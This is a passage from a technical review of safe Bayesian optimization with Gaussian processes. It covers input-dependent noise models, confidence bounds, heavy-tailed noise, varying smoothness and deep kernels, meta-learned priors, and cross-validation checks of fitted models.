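Leaving out the final ρ²(x) gives the variance of f(x) alone. The user doesn't need to know the noise function, because an MCMC algorithm alternates between sampling the curve given the noise levels and sampling the noise levels given the curve. It also samples the hyperparameters of both GPs.

One test of the method used 60 readings of a sine wave whose noise standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1.5 across the domain. The average inferred noise closely matched the true noise. The data determined the curve's lengthscale well, but the noise's lengthscale remained much less certain.

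In *Most Likely Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression*, Kersting, Plagemann and colleagues (2007) replaced slow sampling of the noise levels with a single best estimate.

1. They fit an ordinary GP with constant noise.
2. At each measured input, they draw samples from the GP's prediction and estimate the noise variance as half the average squared difference between the reading and the samples.
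3. They fit a second GP to the logarithms of these estimates.
4. They refit the first GP with the new noise levels and return to step 2 until the results settle.

The loop can oscillate instead of settling, although this was observed only occasionally and near reasonable estimates. Step 2 effectively averages the reading's squared error with the model's current variance, so a single pass corrects a wrong noise level only about halfway.

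They compared the method with an ordinary GP on synthetic data, using 90% of each dataset for training. On three datasets, the two methods had almost identical mean squared errors. The average negative log density of the test values, which penalizes intervals that are too narrow or too wide, improved from 1.57 to 1.46, from 1.66 to 1.37 and from 0.78 to 0.35. A user who checks only the prediction error would not notice that the noise model is wrong. The printed results for a fourth dataset, from a laser instrument, almost exactly repeat those for the third, which may be a copying error.

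Neither method guarantees coverage, and the second GP's kernel and lengthscale can also be wrong. In a safe run, its readings come only from the safe set. Away from those readings, its prediction returns to the prior, which in Goldberg and colleagues' test put the typical noise variance at about 1. A noise lengthscale that is too long would extend the low noise level of the starting region to the edge. A flexible noise model can also fit a real drop in the function as a patch of high noise.

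### Using repeats to fit the noise

Repeated readings give the noise model more direct evidence. *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, by Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), builds them into the fit. If input xᵢ has aᵢ readings, their average has noise variance

ρ²(xᵢ) / aᵢ

and the GP can use one average per distinct input instead of every reading. The method fits a smooth log-variance function and the curve's hyperparameters together, by maximizing one joint likelihood, so the noise function need not be known.

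An older alternative, stochastic kriging, uses the sample variance at each input directly. *Replication or exploration?* (2017) explains that this method needs a minimum number of repeats, and that predicting the noise at a new input requires a separate GP fitted to the sample variances. The joint fit is designed for simulators, where repeating a setting is safe. On a real machine, each repeat uses up a trial and may produce an unsafe outcome.

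### A confidence bound for known noise levels

Kirschner and Krause extend the norm-based theorem to noise that varies. With their scaling constant set to 1, the GP uses Σ in place of λI, and with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every input and after every reading:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ [B + √(2 ln(det(I + Σ⁻¹K)^(1/2) / δ))] σ(x)

The proof divides each reading, and the kernel function attached to its input, by the noise standard deviation at that input. Every rescaled reading then has a noise limit of 1, so Abbasi-Yadkori's original theorem applies. The result also holds when the algorithm chooses inputs based on earlier noisy readings, so SafeOpt could use it directly.

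The user must know the noise function, or an upper limit on it, at each input tried. For a single reading with signal variance 1, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the half-width of the bound at that input is 0.47 if the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and 1.92 if it is 0.5. A user who assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.5 gets the narrower interval, which misses the true function value in about a third of datasets instead of at most 1%. If the user assumes 0.5 everywhere, the bound still holds, but it is about four times as wide as necessary at inputs where the noise standard deviation is 0.1.

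Their experiments measured regret rather than safety, and only for linear functions. Each of the 30 options had its own noise level, between 0.1 and 1. A version of their algorithm that weighs expected regret against the information a reading would provide had lower regret than a rule that picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, even when that rule also used the weighted estimate. The upper-bound rule ranks a quiet option and a noisy one equally if their bounds are the same.

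SafeOpt may have a stronger bias toward noisy inputs, because it tries the input with the widest confidence interval. Once the model uses the correct noise levels, intervals at noisy inputs narrow slowly, so SafeOpt may keep returning to the settings with the least predictable outcomes.

### Avoiding noisy settings

Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, introduce an algorithm, RAHBO, that looks for a setting with a high average and little noise. It maximizes

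f(x) − αρ²(x)

where the user chooses α according to how much noise matters. RAHBO takes k readings at each input and uses their sample variance as a noisy measurement of ρ²(x). A second GP turns these measurements into upper and lower bounds on the noise variance. The GP for f uses the upper bound, which makes its intervals cautious. The search itself uses the lower bound, so that it gives untried settings the benefit of the doubt.

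The user doesn't need to know the noise function, but has to supply a kernel and norm bound for it, as well as an overall upper limit on the noise. Makarova and colleagues prove that the average regret tends to zero for most common kernels. The proof assumes that the error in the sample variance is sub-Gaussian with a known limit. Bounded noise meets the sub-Gaussian condition, but Gaussian noise does not, because its sample variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, whose upper tail is heavier than any Gaussian's.

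"Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization" tests RAHBO by tuning four parameters in a neural network model of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, trained on real measurements. Compared with GP-UCB, RAHBO chose settings with much less noise and only slightly lower pulse energy. In another test on a function with three equally high peaks, GP-UCB sampled the noisiest peak most often. These experiments used β = 2, not the value from the theorem.

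RAHBO has no safety constraint, and in its objective a large enough average can outweigh any amount of noise. To meet the requirement for safe outcomes, a safe version could combine a lower bound on f(x) with an upper bound on ρ(x). RAHBO already combines similar bounds when it recommends a final setting.

The need for repeats would be a serious drawback of such a version. With k = 10, as in two of the experiments, 30 drone flights would cover only three pairs of gains. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) varies k with the estimated uncertainty instead of fixing it. It proves a regret bound and applies the method to tuning reinforcement learning.

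### Safe optimization with other noise models

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, apply the scenario approach, which Tokmak's earlier work used to estimate the norm, to the noise. They assume that the user knows the norm of f and can draw random samples from the noise distribution. If the noise varies, this means knowing its distribution at each input. After each reading, the algorithm draws a batch of artificial noise values and records the largest absolute value, ε̄. After t readings, apart from a factor just below 1, the multiplier is

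β = B + √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²) / √λ

With their settings, the batch has 71 samples in the first round and 135 in the thirtieth, enough for 99.9% confidence that each real error has at least a 90% chance of being below its limit.

The safety proof treats this 90% as the chance that all the errors in a run stay below their limits. If the errors are independent, that chance could be as low as 4% for 30 errors. In practice the gap may matter little for Gaussian noise, because the multiplier depends only on the combined size of the errors. If √λ equals the noise standard deviation, the noise term is about 15 after 30 readings, while the real errors would typically give 5.5. But a multiplier this large slows exploration.

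In one experiment with heavy-tailed noise whose scale grew with the input, the standard algorithm made unsafe trials and the new one did not. But the standard algorithm's noise limit was R = 0.00001, while the scale of the real noise was 0.2 at an input of 1, so its failures show the effect of assuming almost no noise rather than the effect of heavy tails. The new algorithm also tuned two controller parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm over 200 trials without a violation, but that test assumed constant Gaussian noise. The new algorithm defines safety in terms of the mean, so it does not limit individual outcomes.

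In the interval that Molodchyk and colleagues derive from Wiener kernel regression, described earlier, the noise that reaches the prediction has variance

s²(x) = λ k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻²k(x)

and the half-width is B√(σ²(x) − s²(x)) + √(2 ln(2/δ)) s(x). In 100 simulated runs, two older bounds led to 117% and 210% more cumulative regret. The theorem and the test both assume constant noise, which must be Gaussian or sub-Gaussian, with a known level.

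For inputs fixed in advance, the same argument extends to noise that varies across inputs. The GP mean is a weighted sum of the readings with weights qᵢ, so independent errors contribute a variance of Σ qᵢ²ρ²(xᵢ), even if the user calculated the weights with the wrong λ. Using this sum in place of s²(x) in the noise term corrects the interval. In the example with four repeats, this correction gives a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.05. The user again has to know the noise levels at the measured inputs.

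### Heavy-tailed noise

The sub-Gaussian condition fails if very large errors are more common than under any Gaussian distribution, as Tokmak and colleagues say happens with network delays and some radar and laser measurements. A correct standard deviation is then not enough. For example, an error of more than six standard deviations has a probability of about two in a billion under a Gaussian distribution, but about one in 500 under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. With the t distribution, the chance of at least one such error in 30 readings is 5.5%. A single reading that is far too high can be enough to certify an unsafe neighbour.

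Some algorithms handle heavy-tailed noise, including a version of GP-UCB that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2019. According to Tokmak and colleagues, this work assumes the same noise distribution at every input and does not handle safety constraints. Several of the methods also need a known upper bound on the average of the error's absolute value raised to some power between 1 and 2.

Taking the median of three repeated readings partly helps when the noise is symmetric. In the t example, the median is more than six standard deviations too high about three times in a million, compared with about once in 1,000 for a single reading. The median's errors are still not sub-Gaussian, so the norm-based bound does not cover them either.

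## Functions whose smoothness varies, and kernels learned by neural networks

Like the noise, the smoothness of a function can vary across the input space. A stationary kernel can't represent this because it applies one lengthscale everywhere. Safety scores often vary in this way. For example, the drone's tracking score improved steadily as its controller reacted faster, then collapsed when the drone became unstable.

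### A plateau that ends in a cliff

Take a score with one input and a safety threshold of 0:

f(x) = 1 − 0.1x − 2 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 2)))

The score falls slowly and almost linearly from x = 0, then drops by 2 near x = 2. It is below the threshold from x = 1.98 onwards.

Suppose the algorithm has exact readings of 1 at input 0 and 0.95 at input 0.5, and the user fits the lengthscale of an SE kernel with signal variance 1. The estimated lengthscale is 10, and with β = 2 the model certifies every input up to about 5.6. A third reading at 0.25 lies on the same straight line. It raises the estimate to about 17 and extends the certified range to about 10, so more data from the plateau make the model more overconfident. In the earlier cosine example, by contrast, a third reading between the first two revealed the curvature and corrected most of the error.

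A lengthscale that suits the cliff would be about 0.1. With that lengthscale, a single reading of 1 certifies only inputs within 0.05, so the algorithm needs dozens of trials to cross a plateau where the function barely changes. LoSBO has the same problem, because the user must set L to about 10 to account for the cliff, which limits each step to 0.1.

### Letting the lengthscale vary

Mark Gibbs's 1997 doctoral thesis gives a kernel whose lengthscale ℓ(x) depends on the input. With one input, it is

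k(x, x′) = κ² √( 2ℓ(x)ℓ(x′) / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²) ) · exp( −(x − x′)² / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²) )

If ℓ is constant, this is the SE kernel. If the lengthscales at two inputs differ, the square root is below 1 and reduces their correlation, no matter how close they are. With a lengthscale of 10 on the plateau and 0.1 at the cliff, the correlation between a plateau input and a cliff input is at most 0.14. A single reading of 1 on the plateau then gives a lower bound of about −1.8 at the cliff, so the algorithm does not go there. Paciorek and Schervish (2004) extended the construction to several input dimensions and to other kernels, including the Matérn family.

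The user has to know where ℓ(x) becomes short, or learn it from data. They can learn it by modelling the logarithm of ℓ(x) with a second GP, like the one for the noise variance in the previous section, but the necessary readings are hard to get. If the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the cliff lowers the score by more than that only from x = 1.85 onwards, so a safe reading can reveal the cliff only in a strip 0.13 wide. An algorithm that has fitted a long lengthscale on the plateau will probably jump over this strip. A cautious user can set the second GP's prior mean to a short lengthscale, so that the model predicts rapid variation wherever it has no data. The user then has to guess both that value and how quickly the lengthscale returns to it away from the data.

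Input warping keeps the stationary kernel but applies it to w(x), an increasing function of the input. The local lengthscale becomes ℓ/w′(x), so f can vary quickly where w is steep. Snoek and colleagues (2014) take w from a family with two adjustable parameters per input. With so few parameters, readings on the plateau largely determine the warp at the cliff. A reliable fit needs readings on both sides of the point where the smoothness changes, but one side is partly or wholly unsafe, which limits the readings a safe run can take there. An engineer can avoid fitting w by choosing it beforehand, for example a logarithmic scale for a gain.

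Local models divide the domain into regions, each with its own GP and lengthscale. In a region without readings, the GP stays at its prior, so readings from neighboring regions cannot certify any point there as safe. This is safe, but the search stops at the border. If the models share information across the border, the user again has to assume how the lengthscale changes there. The local RKHS norms described earlier also rely on data from within each region.

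### Deep kernels

Deep kernel learning replaces the hand-chosen warp with a neural network g. The network converts each input into a few numbers, called features, and an ordinary kernel compares the features:

k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′))

When a neural network is used to learn the kernel, its weights become hyperparameters, usually chosen by maximizing the marginal likelihood. *Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction II* (2024) uses such a model to tune the lenses of an electron microscope and updates the weights as measurements arrive, with the aim of faster convergence.

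For a safety proof, the choice of the feature map g matters even more than the choice of lengthscale. Every function in the RKHS of a deep kernel has the form h(g(x)), so it takes the same value at any two inputs with the same features. If g gives the same features to an input on the plateau and one beyond the cliff, the true function is outside the RKHS and no norm bound B is valid. The GP also predicts the same mean and standard deviation for both inputs, so the algorithm certifies both as safe or neither.

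### Why training can correlate everything

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the marginal likelihood can push the network towards such a mapping. Write the kernel matrix with its noise as κ²A, where κ² is the signal variance. The matrix A holds the correlations between the inputs, with the ratio of noise variance to signal variance added on the diagonal. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood of n readings y is

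−(n/2) log κ² − ½ log det A − yᵀA⁻¹y / (2κ²)

1. The last term measures the fit. Setting the derivative with respect to κ² to zero gives κ² = yᵀA⁻¹y / n.
2. At this value, the fit term equals −n/2 for every network and every dataset.
3. Trained kernels can therefore differ in marginal likelihood only through the complexity penalty, (n/2) log κ² + ½ log det A.
4. They argue that κ cannot shrink much without spoiling the fit, so training mainly reduces det A, which falls as the correlations approach 1.

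Unlike a large network, a kernel with a single lengthscale cannot raise all the correlations and still fit the data, because raising them makes it too smooth.

They tested this on 200 readings of a function of one input, using a network with about 5,350 weights. In five runs from different starting weights, the fit term settled near −100, as predicted. The trained kernel assigned a nearly perfect correlation to almost every pair of inputs. It made jagged predictions and extrapolated wildly, while an SE kernel gave a smooth fit. The same network overfitted less when trained without a GP. The deep kernel overfitted much more on a smaller subset of the data.

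Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute step 4. Wilson and his co-authors introduced deep kernel learning, and they point out that the best κ² depends on the kernel and the data. Substituting it into the penalty gives

(n/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y / n) + ½ log det A

The first part still penalizes a poor fit. If it didn't, they add, fitting an ordinary SE kernel would always produce a very long lengthscale and an almost straight line.

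Their algebra is right, and the constant fit term alone does not prove that training will correlate everything. But a flexible network can keep both parts of the penalty low by placing all the inputs very close together in feature space, in an order that makes the readings change smoothly from one to the next. The determinant then falls faster than the fit worsens. The experiments suggest this happens in practice.

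Ober and colleagues also used five standard regression datasets. In each cell of the table, the first number is the log marginal likelihood per training point, or a lower bound on it. The second is the average log density of the test values, which is low if the intervals are too narrow.

| Data | SE kernel | Deep kernel, trained on all data at once | Deep kernel, trained on small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
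| Boston | −1.66 / −0.33 | 2.47 / −67.55 | 0.47 / −1.12 |
| Energy | −0.07 / 0.15 | 3.01 / −2.63 | 1.21 / 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.14 / 0.33 | 1.41 / 1.33 | 2.62 / 1.73 |
| Power | 0.01 / 0.07 | 0.57 / −0.02 | 0.25 / 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.06 / −1.00 | −0.32 / −1.86 | −0.35 / −1.29 |

When trained on all the data at once, the deep kernel had a higher marginal likelihood than the SE kernel on every dataset but a worse test score on four of the five. A user who compared the kernels by marginal likelihood would have chosen the deep one every time. Its score on the Boston data was −67.55, which means its errors were typically about 12 times the predicted standard deviation, if that standard deviation was similar at all test points.

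Small batches reduced the overfitting, apparently because the randomness in each training step keeps the network from fitting the data too closely. The effect depends on the batch size. In an experiment on predicting people's ages from photographs, increasing the batch from 100 to 200 images raised the bound on the marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 but lowered the test score from −4.74 to −10.43. The batches for the regression datasets held 32 or 100 points, more than the drone's whole run provided.

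Averaging over the weights instead of choosing one set removed the overfitting in the example with one input, even with the smaller subset. Far from the data, the averaged model's predictive uncertainty was larger than the SE kernel's. An approximate version raised the test score from −4.74 to 0.42 on the photographs, but only from −1.13 to −1.11 on an image classification task. In a safe run, the prior on the weights would matter as much as the hyperprior on a lengthscale, and engineers have even less basis for choosing it.

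Wilson and colleagues respond that deep kernels regularly perform well when trained on all the data at once, even on small datasets that grow during use. They recommend training carefully, for example by training the network first and then freezing it, or by scoring it on how well it predicts later data from earlier data. However, a model that performs well on average can still occasionally be severely overconfident, which can make a run unsafe.

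### Feature collapse

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe a problem they call feature collapse. An unconstrained network can give inputs unlike the training data the same features as familiar inputs, and the GP then assigns them just as little uncertainty. In one of their examples, the network mapped a two-dimensional input space onto a single line and placed a point far from both classes on top of one of them.

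Their remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

a·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ b·d(x, x′), with a > 0

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps the features from changing abruptly. They describe three ways to impose it:

- **A gradient penalty** during training is easy to add, but it only discourages violations, and the result depends on the penalty's weight.
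- **Spectral normalization with residual connections** limits how far each layer can stretch distances, and adds each layer's input to its output so that differences between inputs survive. They chose this method because it is stable and fast.
- **Reversible networks** can guarantee the constraint, but they need much more memory and are hard to train.

To test the remedy, they trained deep kernels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the probability that a model was more uncertain about a random photograph of a house number than about a random CIFAR-10 image. With the constraint, this probability rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.96 for one deep kernel and from 0.88 to 0.96 for another. The comparison overstates the effect of the constraint, because the constrained and unconstrained models used different networks. An ordinary classifier with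 the newer network and no GP scored 0.93.

This measure also depends only on how the model ranks inputs by uncertainty, so dividing every standard deviation by ten would not change it but would make most safety bounds invalid. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees correct uncertainty, and that some layers of their network do not satisfy the constraint.

In a safe run, the constraint would rule out the worst case, in which an unsafe input has exactly the same features as a safe one. But the kernel that compares the features still has a lengthscale ℓ, which can be far too long if the user fits it to readings from a plateau. The resulting lengthscale on the original inputs can be as long as ℓ/a.

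### Priors learned from earlier tasks

Many studies of safe Bayesian optimization keep the hyperparameters fixed, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026). A deep kernel can also be kept fixed if it is trained on data from earlier tasks, such as tuning the same robot for other movements. The earlier runs may also have come close to cliffs that the new run has not reached.

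In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) train such a prior in two stages. They first choose a lengthscale and signal variance for a plain SE kernel by checking its intervals on the earlier tasks.

1. For each task, they give the GP the first t readings and use it to predict the remaining ones. They repeat this for every t.
2. They calculate intervals at 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%, and check whether each interval contains at least the stated share of the remaining readings.
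3. For the safety constraint, they accept a lengthscale and variance only if the intervals pass at every level, for every t and every task. When only one reading remains, it must lie inside even the 80% interval.
4. Among the accepted pairs, they choose the one with the smallest average standard deviation.

Each check is slow, so the search skips pairs of lengthscale and signal variance whose result it can infer. If a pair fails, the search also rules out every pair with a longer lengthscale and a smaller signal variance. If a pair passes, the search skips more cautious pairs, because they would only widen the intervals. The inference about lengthscales is a rule of thumb that can fail if the signal variance is smaller than the variance of the data. The search therefore uses standardized data, which have a variance of 1, and considers only signal variances of at least 1.

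The second stage trains neural networks for the GP's mean and kernel, using the method from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*. The training objective combines the marginal likelihood on the earlier tasks with a penalty for differing from the plain GP at randomly chosen inputs. The penalty keeps the learned prior close to the plain GP where the earlier tasks provide little data. It also discourages the network from learning a kernel that correlates every input with every other.

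They tested the method on two families of artificial functions and on a simulated positioning robot for inspecting silicon wafers. The robot's controller had three gains, the safety constraint limited vibrations, and each task was a movement of a different length, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. The search found good settings much faster with the learned prior than with the plain GP, and no run violated a constraint. For the robot, they also tried a grid of lengthscales and variances, and every pair that passed the calibration check led to a safe run of 200 trials.

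These results are encouraging, particularly because the vibration constraint was far from smooth, but the samples were small. Each setting had at least four test tasks with five runs each. Twenty safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per run. If only the four tasks count as independent, up to 53% of tasks could cause failures.

The earlier data also came from safe runs, so the calibration check tests predictions only at inputs that SafeOpt had certified and found safe. A lengthscale that would certify inputs beyond a cliff can pass the check if no earlier run went there. To collect the earlier data, Rothfuss and colleagues had to run SafeOpt with lengthscales they had chosen by hand. The robot prior needed 20 such tasks with 400 readings each. The method therefore helps an engineer who tunes many similar machines, but only after someone has tuned several of them safely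 without it.

Rothfuss and colleagues warn that safety may fail if the new task differs systematically from the earlier ones, a case they did not test. The penalty that keeps the prior close to the plain GP helps where the earlier tasks left little data, but not where they left plenty and the function has since changed. Suppose the score at x = 1.8 averaged 0.8 in the earlier tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the cliff was always at x = 2. With β = 2, a prior with these figures has a lower bound of 0.6 at that input, enough to certify it as safe before any readings from the new run. But if a heavier load has moved the new machine's cliff to x = 1.5, a trial at 1.8 is unsafe.

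## Checking a fitted model against its own data

A lengthscale fitted on a plateau or a prior learned on other machines may be wrong for the current machine, and only readings from the current run can show this directly. A user can hold out some of these readings, predict them from the rest and compare the errors with the predicted standard deviations. Such checks need no extra trials and can expose a bad model, but they test it only at settings already tried.

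### Leaving out one reading

Leaving out each reading in turn seems to require a new GP every time, but one matrix inverse is enough. In this section, K includes the noise variance λ on its diagonal. If ŷᵢ is the prediction of reading yᵢ from all the others, then

residual: yᵢ − ŷᵢ = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

variance: 1 / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

Bachoc (2013), in *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*, uses these formulas for noise-free readings, and the algebra is the same with noise. Multiplying row i of K⁻¹ by the variance gives a row with 1 in position i and, in every other position, minus the weight of the corresponding reading in ŷᵢ. Multiplying the original row i of K⁻¹ by y therefore gives the residual divided by the variance.

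The standardized residual is the residual divided by its standard deviation. If the model is correct, it lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. The table shows standardized residuals for sets of three readings at inputs 0, 0.5 and 1, computed with an SE kernel with signal variance 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The first set comes from the plateau of the earlier cliff example. In the second set, the score has begun to fall.

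| Readings | Lengthscale | At x = 0 | At x = 0.5 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.95, 0.9 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.40 | 0.53 |
| 1, 0.95, 0.9 | 4 | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.4 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.63 | −0.68 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.4 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.61 | −2.51 |

The check works when the readings include the fall in the score. With a lengthscale of 4, the last reading is then 2.5 standard deviations below its prediction, which is a good reason to try a shorter lengthscale. When the readings are all on the plateau, both lengthscales pass the check, and the longer one has smaller residuals. But with β = 2 and a threshold of 0, the model with the longer lengthscale certifies x = 2.5 as safe, although the true score there is −1.25.

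The pattern of errors can help identify the cause. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, explain how to interpret it when a GP stands in for a slow computer simulation. Large errors close to other readings suggest that the lengthscale is too long, and unexpectedly small errors there suggest that it is too short. Large errors of the same sign in one region suggest a wrong mean function or smoothness that varies. If large errors show no pattern, the signal variance may be wrong. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) notes that mild structure is common even in good fits with one input, so faint patterns may not indicate a problem.

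### Checking the errors together

Errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so each can look normal when the combination is very unlikely. Suppose the model assigns two errors a correlation of 0.9, and one turns out to be one standard deviation too high and the other one too low. Bastos and O'Hagan detect such cases with the squared Mahalanobis distance. For m new readings y*, with predicted means μ* and predicted covariance matrix V, it is

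D = (y* − μ*)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y* − μ*)

D is 20 for the two errors, although its expected value is 2. If both errors were one standard deviation too high, D would be 1.05.

If the hyperparameters are fixed and the model is correct, D follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Bastos and O'Hagan use a scaled F distribution, which also allows for uncertainty in the signal variance.

In their test, they fitted a GP to 20 values of a function with two inputs and predicted 25 more. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 values, about as many as expected, so a user who only counted misses would have accepted the model. The sum of squared standardized errors was 24.4, close to the expected 25. But D was 70.4, whereas a correct model would give 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.4.

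To find the cause, they used a pivoted Cholesky decomposition to split D into uncorrelated errors, one for each new value. The decomposition starts with the value with the most uncertain prediction, then repeatedly takes the one with the most uncertainty remaining given those already taken. Large errors early in this order point to the signal variance or to smoothness that varies, while large errors late in it point to the lengthscale or the kernel. The two largest errors came at the end, both at small values of the first input. After they added the 25 values and five more to the data, the fitted lengthscale for that input fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

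The distance D is especially sensitive when the kernel is too smooth. *Interpolating between small- and large-g expansions using Bayesian Model Mixing* (2022) reports enormous distances for an SE kernel at only three test points, but normal ones for a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. The SE kernel makes V nearly singular, so even a slight departure from the assumed smoothness produces a huge distance. Rounding errors can have the same effect, so an enormous D is a reason to check the arithmetic as well as the kernel.

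### Setting hyperparameters by leaving readings out

The user can also choose hyperparameters with leave-one-out errors. To estimate the signal variance, the user sets it to 1 and averages the squared standardized residuals. For exact readings and the same starting value, maximum likelihood gives yᵀK⁻¹y/n instead.

Bachoc compared maximum likelihood and leave-one-out estimation when the kernel was wrong. In tests with 70 readings of five-input functions, leave-one-out gave more accurate predictive variances when the kernel error was large and the inputs were random or spread out irregularly. Maximum likelihood did better on a regular grid, because the leave-one-out estimate suited predictions at the grid's spacing but not at other distances. Leave-one-out could have a similar problem in a safe run, where the readings are close together but the next step may be longer.

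Bachoc also used two standard test functions with 100 readings each. The table shows the typical factor by which the predicted variance was above or below the actual squared error, so 1 is ideal.

| Function and kernel | Maximum likelihood | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Ishigami (3 inputs), exponential kernel, lengthscales fixed at 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Ishigami, SE kernel, one well-chosen lengthscale | 1.2 | 1.3 |
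| Morris (10 inputs), exponential kernel, ten fitted lengthscales | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Morris, SE kernel, ten fitted lengthscales | 2.2 | 4.8 |

Both functions are smooth, so the very rough exponential kernel is the wrong choice, and with it leave-one-out does better than maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood does better with the suitable SE kernel, by a wide margin when there are ten lengthscales to fit. Bachoc also warns that leave-one-out can overestimate lengthscales, and had to penalize very large signal variances to prevent this. Karvonen and Oates showed that the leave-one-out estimate can be infinite on constant data.

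Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation with the Brownian Motion Prior*, studied two ways to estimate the signal variance. They proved that maximum likelihood gives intervals that shrink at the same rate as the error for functions with smoothness up to 1, and that leave-one-out cross-validation does so for smoothness up to 3/2. Both results assume exact readings of a function of one input and a kernel whose random functions are continuous but very jagged, with smoothness 1/2.

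The additional functions are all smoother than the kernel assumes, so maximum likelihood gives intervals that are too wide, which wastes trials but does not reduce safety. If the function is rougher than the kernel assumes, the maximum likelihood and leave-one-out estimates grow at the same rate. In one such example, the leave-one-out intervals were about 13% wider. The theorem therefore supports using leave-one-out to avoid excess caution, but gives no reason to expect it to prevent overconfidence.

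Naslidnyk and colleagues extend the range to smoothness 2 by leaving the first and last readings out of the average, because they are harder to predict than interior readings. In safe exploration, this would discard the errors most similar to the ones that matter.

### From the interior to the edge

Leaving out an interior reading tests interpolation, but SafeOpt's riskiest decisions depend on extrapolation. In the plateau example with a lengthscale of 4, noise makes up 66% of the predicted variance of the middle reading, but only 12% of the variance of a new reading at x = 2.5. The interior check therefore mainly tests the noise level, while the decision at the edge depends mainly on the kernel.

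A better check hides a whole block of readings at the edge and predicts it from the rest. For a block b, the residuals and their covariance matrix are

residuals: ([K⁻¹]_bb)⁻¹ [K⁻¹y]_b

covariance: ([K⁻¹]_bb)⁻¹

where the subscript selects the rows and columns that belong to the block. Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, develop fast formulas of this kind. They also show that correcting the leave-one-out estimate of the signal variance for correlations between residuals turns it back into the maximum likelihood estimate.

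The block should be as wide as the step the algorithm is about to take. In the plateau example, the candidate at x = 2.5 is 1.5 beyond the last reading, but the readings span only 1, so no block is wide enough to test that step. A cautious user could refuse any step longer than those already tested in this way. This rule would have prevented the unsafe trial, but it would not help if the cliff were just beyond the last reading.

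The user can also record a prediction before each new trial and compare it with the result:

zₜ = (yₜ − μₜ₋₁(xₜ)) / √(σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ) + λ)

SafeOpt tends to choose inputs near the edge of the safe set, so its standardized one-step-ahead prediction errors test the extrapolations it relies on. If the function is a draw from the assumed GP and the noise is Gaussian, these errors are independent standard normal variables, even though earlier readings influence the choice of inputs. However, each error can be computed only after its trial has been run, and that trial may cause a crash.

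The hyperparameters must be fixed before the readings that test them. Suppose each reading is predicted from the earlier ones, and each error is divided by its predicted standard deviation. The squares of these errors sum to yᵀK⁻¹y, so if the readings are exact, fitting the signal variance to them by maximum likelihood makes the average square exactly 1, however wrong the kernel is. Fitting it by leave-one-out cross-validation does the same to the standardized leave-one-out residuals.

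### How much can 20 checks reveal?

Suppose a user makes 20 independent checks of 95% intervals and raises an alarm if too many readings fall outside them. The table shows the probability of an alarm for several true miss rates.

| Alarm at | True rate 5% (false alarm) | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 misses | 26% | 61% | 93% |
| 3 misses | 7.5% | 32% | 79% |
| 4 misses | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
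| 5 misses | 0.3% | 4% | 37% |

With 20 independent checks and an alarm at four misses, false alarms are rare, but a model that misses four times as often as it should goes undetected 41% of the time. With 30 checks and an alarm at five misses, which gives the same false alarm rate, the model is still detected only 74% of the time. Leave-one-out residuals share most of their data, so 20 of them usually contain less information than 20 independent checks.

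Counting misses also ignores their size. If the errors are Gaussian, a true miss rate of 20% means they are typically 1.53 times as large as predicted. Using the sum of the squared errors instead of the number of misses raises the detection rate from 59% to about 76% at the same false alarm rate.

### Disproving a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant

Two readings can be enough to disprove some assumptions. If the readings are exact, yᵀK⁻¹y is the lower limit on ‖f‖² described earlier, so the norm bound B is wrong for that kernel if yᵀK⁻¹y exceeds B². For example, readings of 1 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 0.5 require a norm of at least 3.3 under an SE kernel with lengthscale 4, which disproves B = 2. With a lengthscale of 1, the same readings require a norm of only 1.17. The test therefore refutes only the combination of kernel and bound, and the user has to decide which to change.

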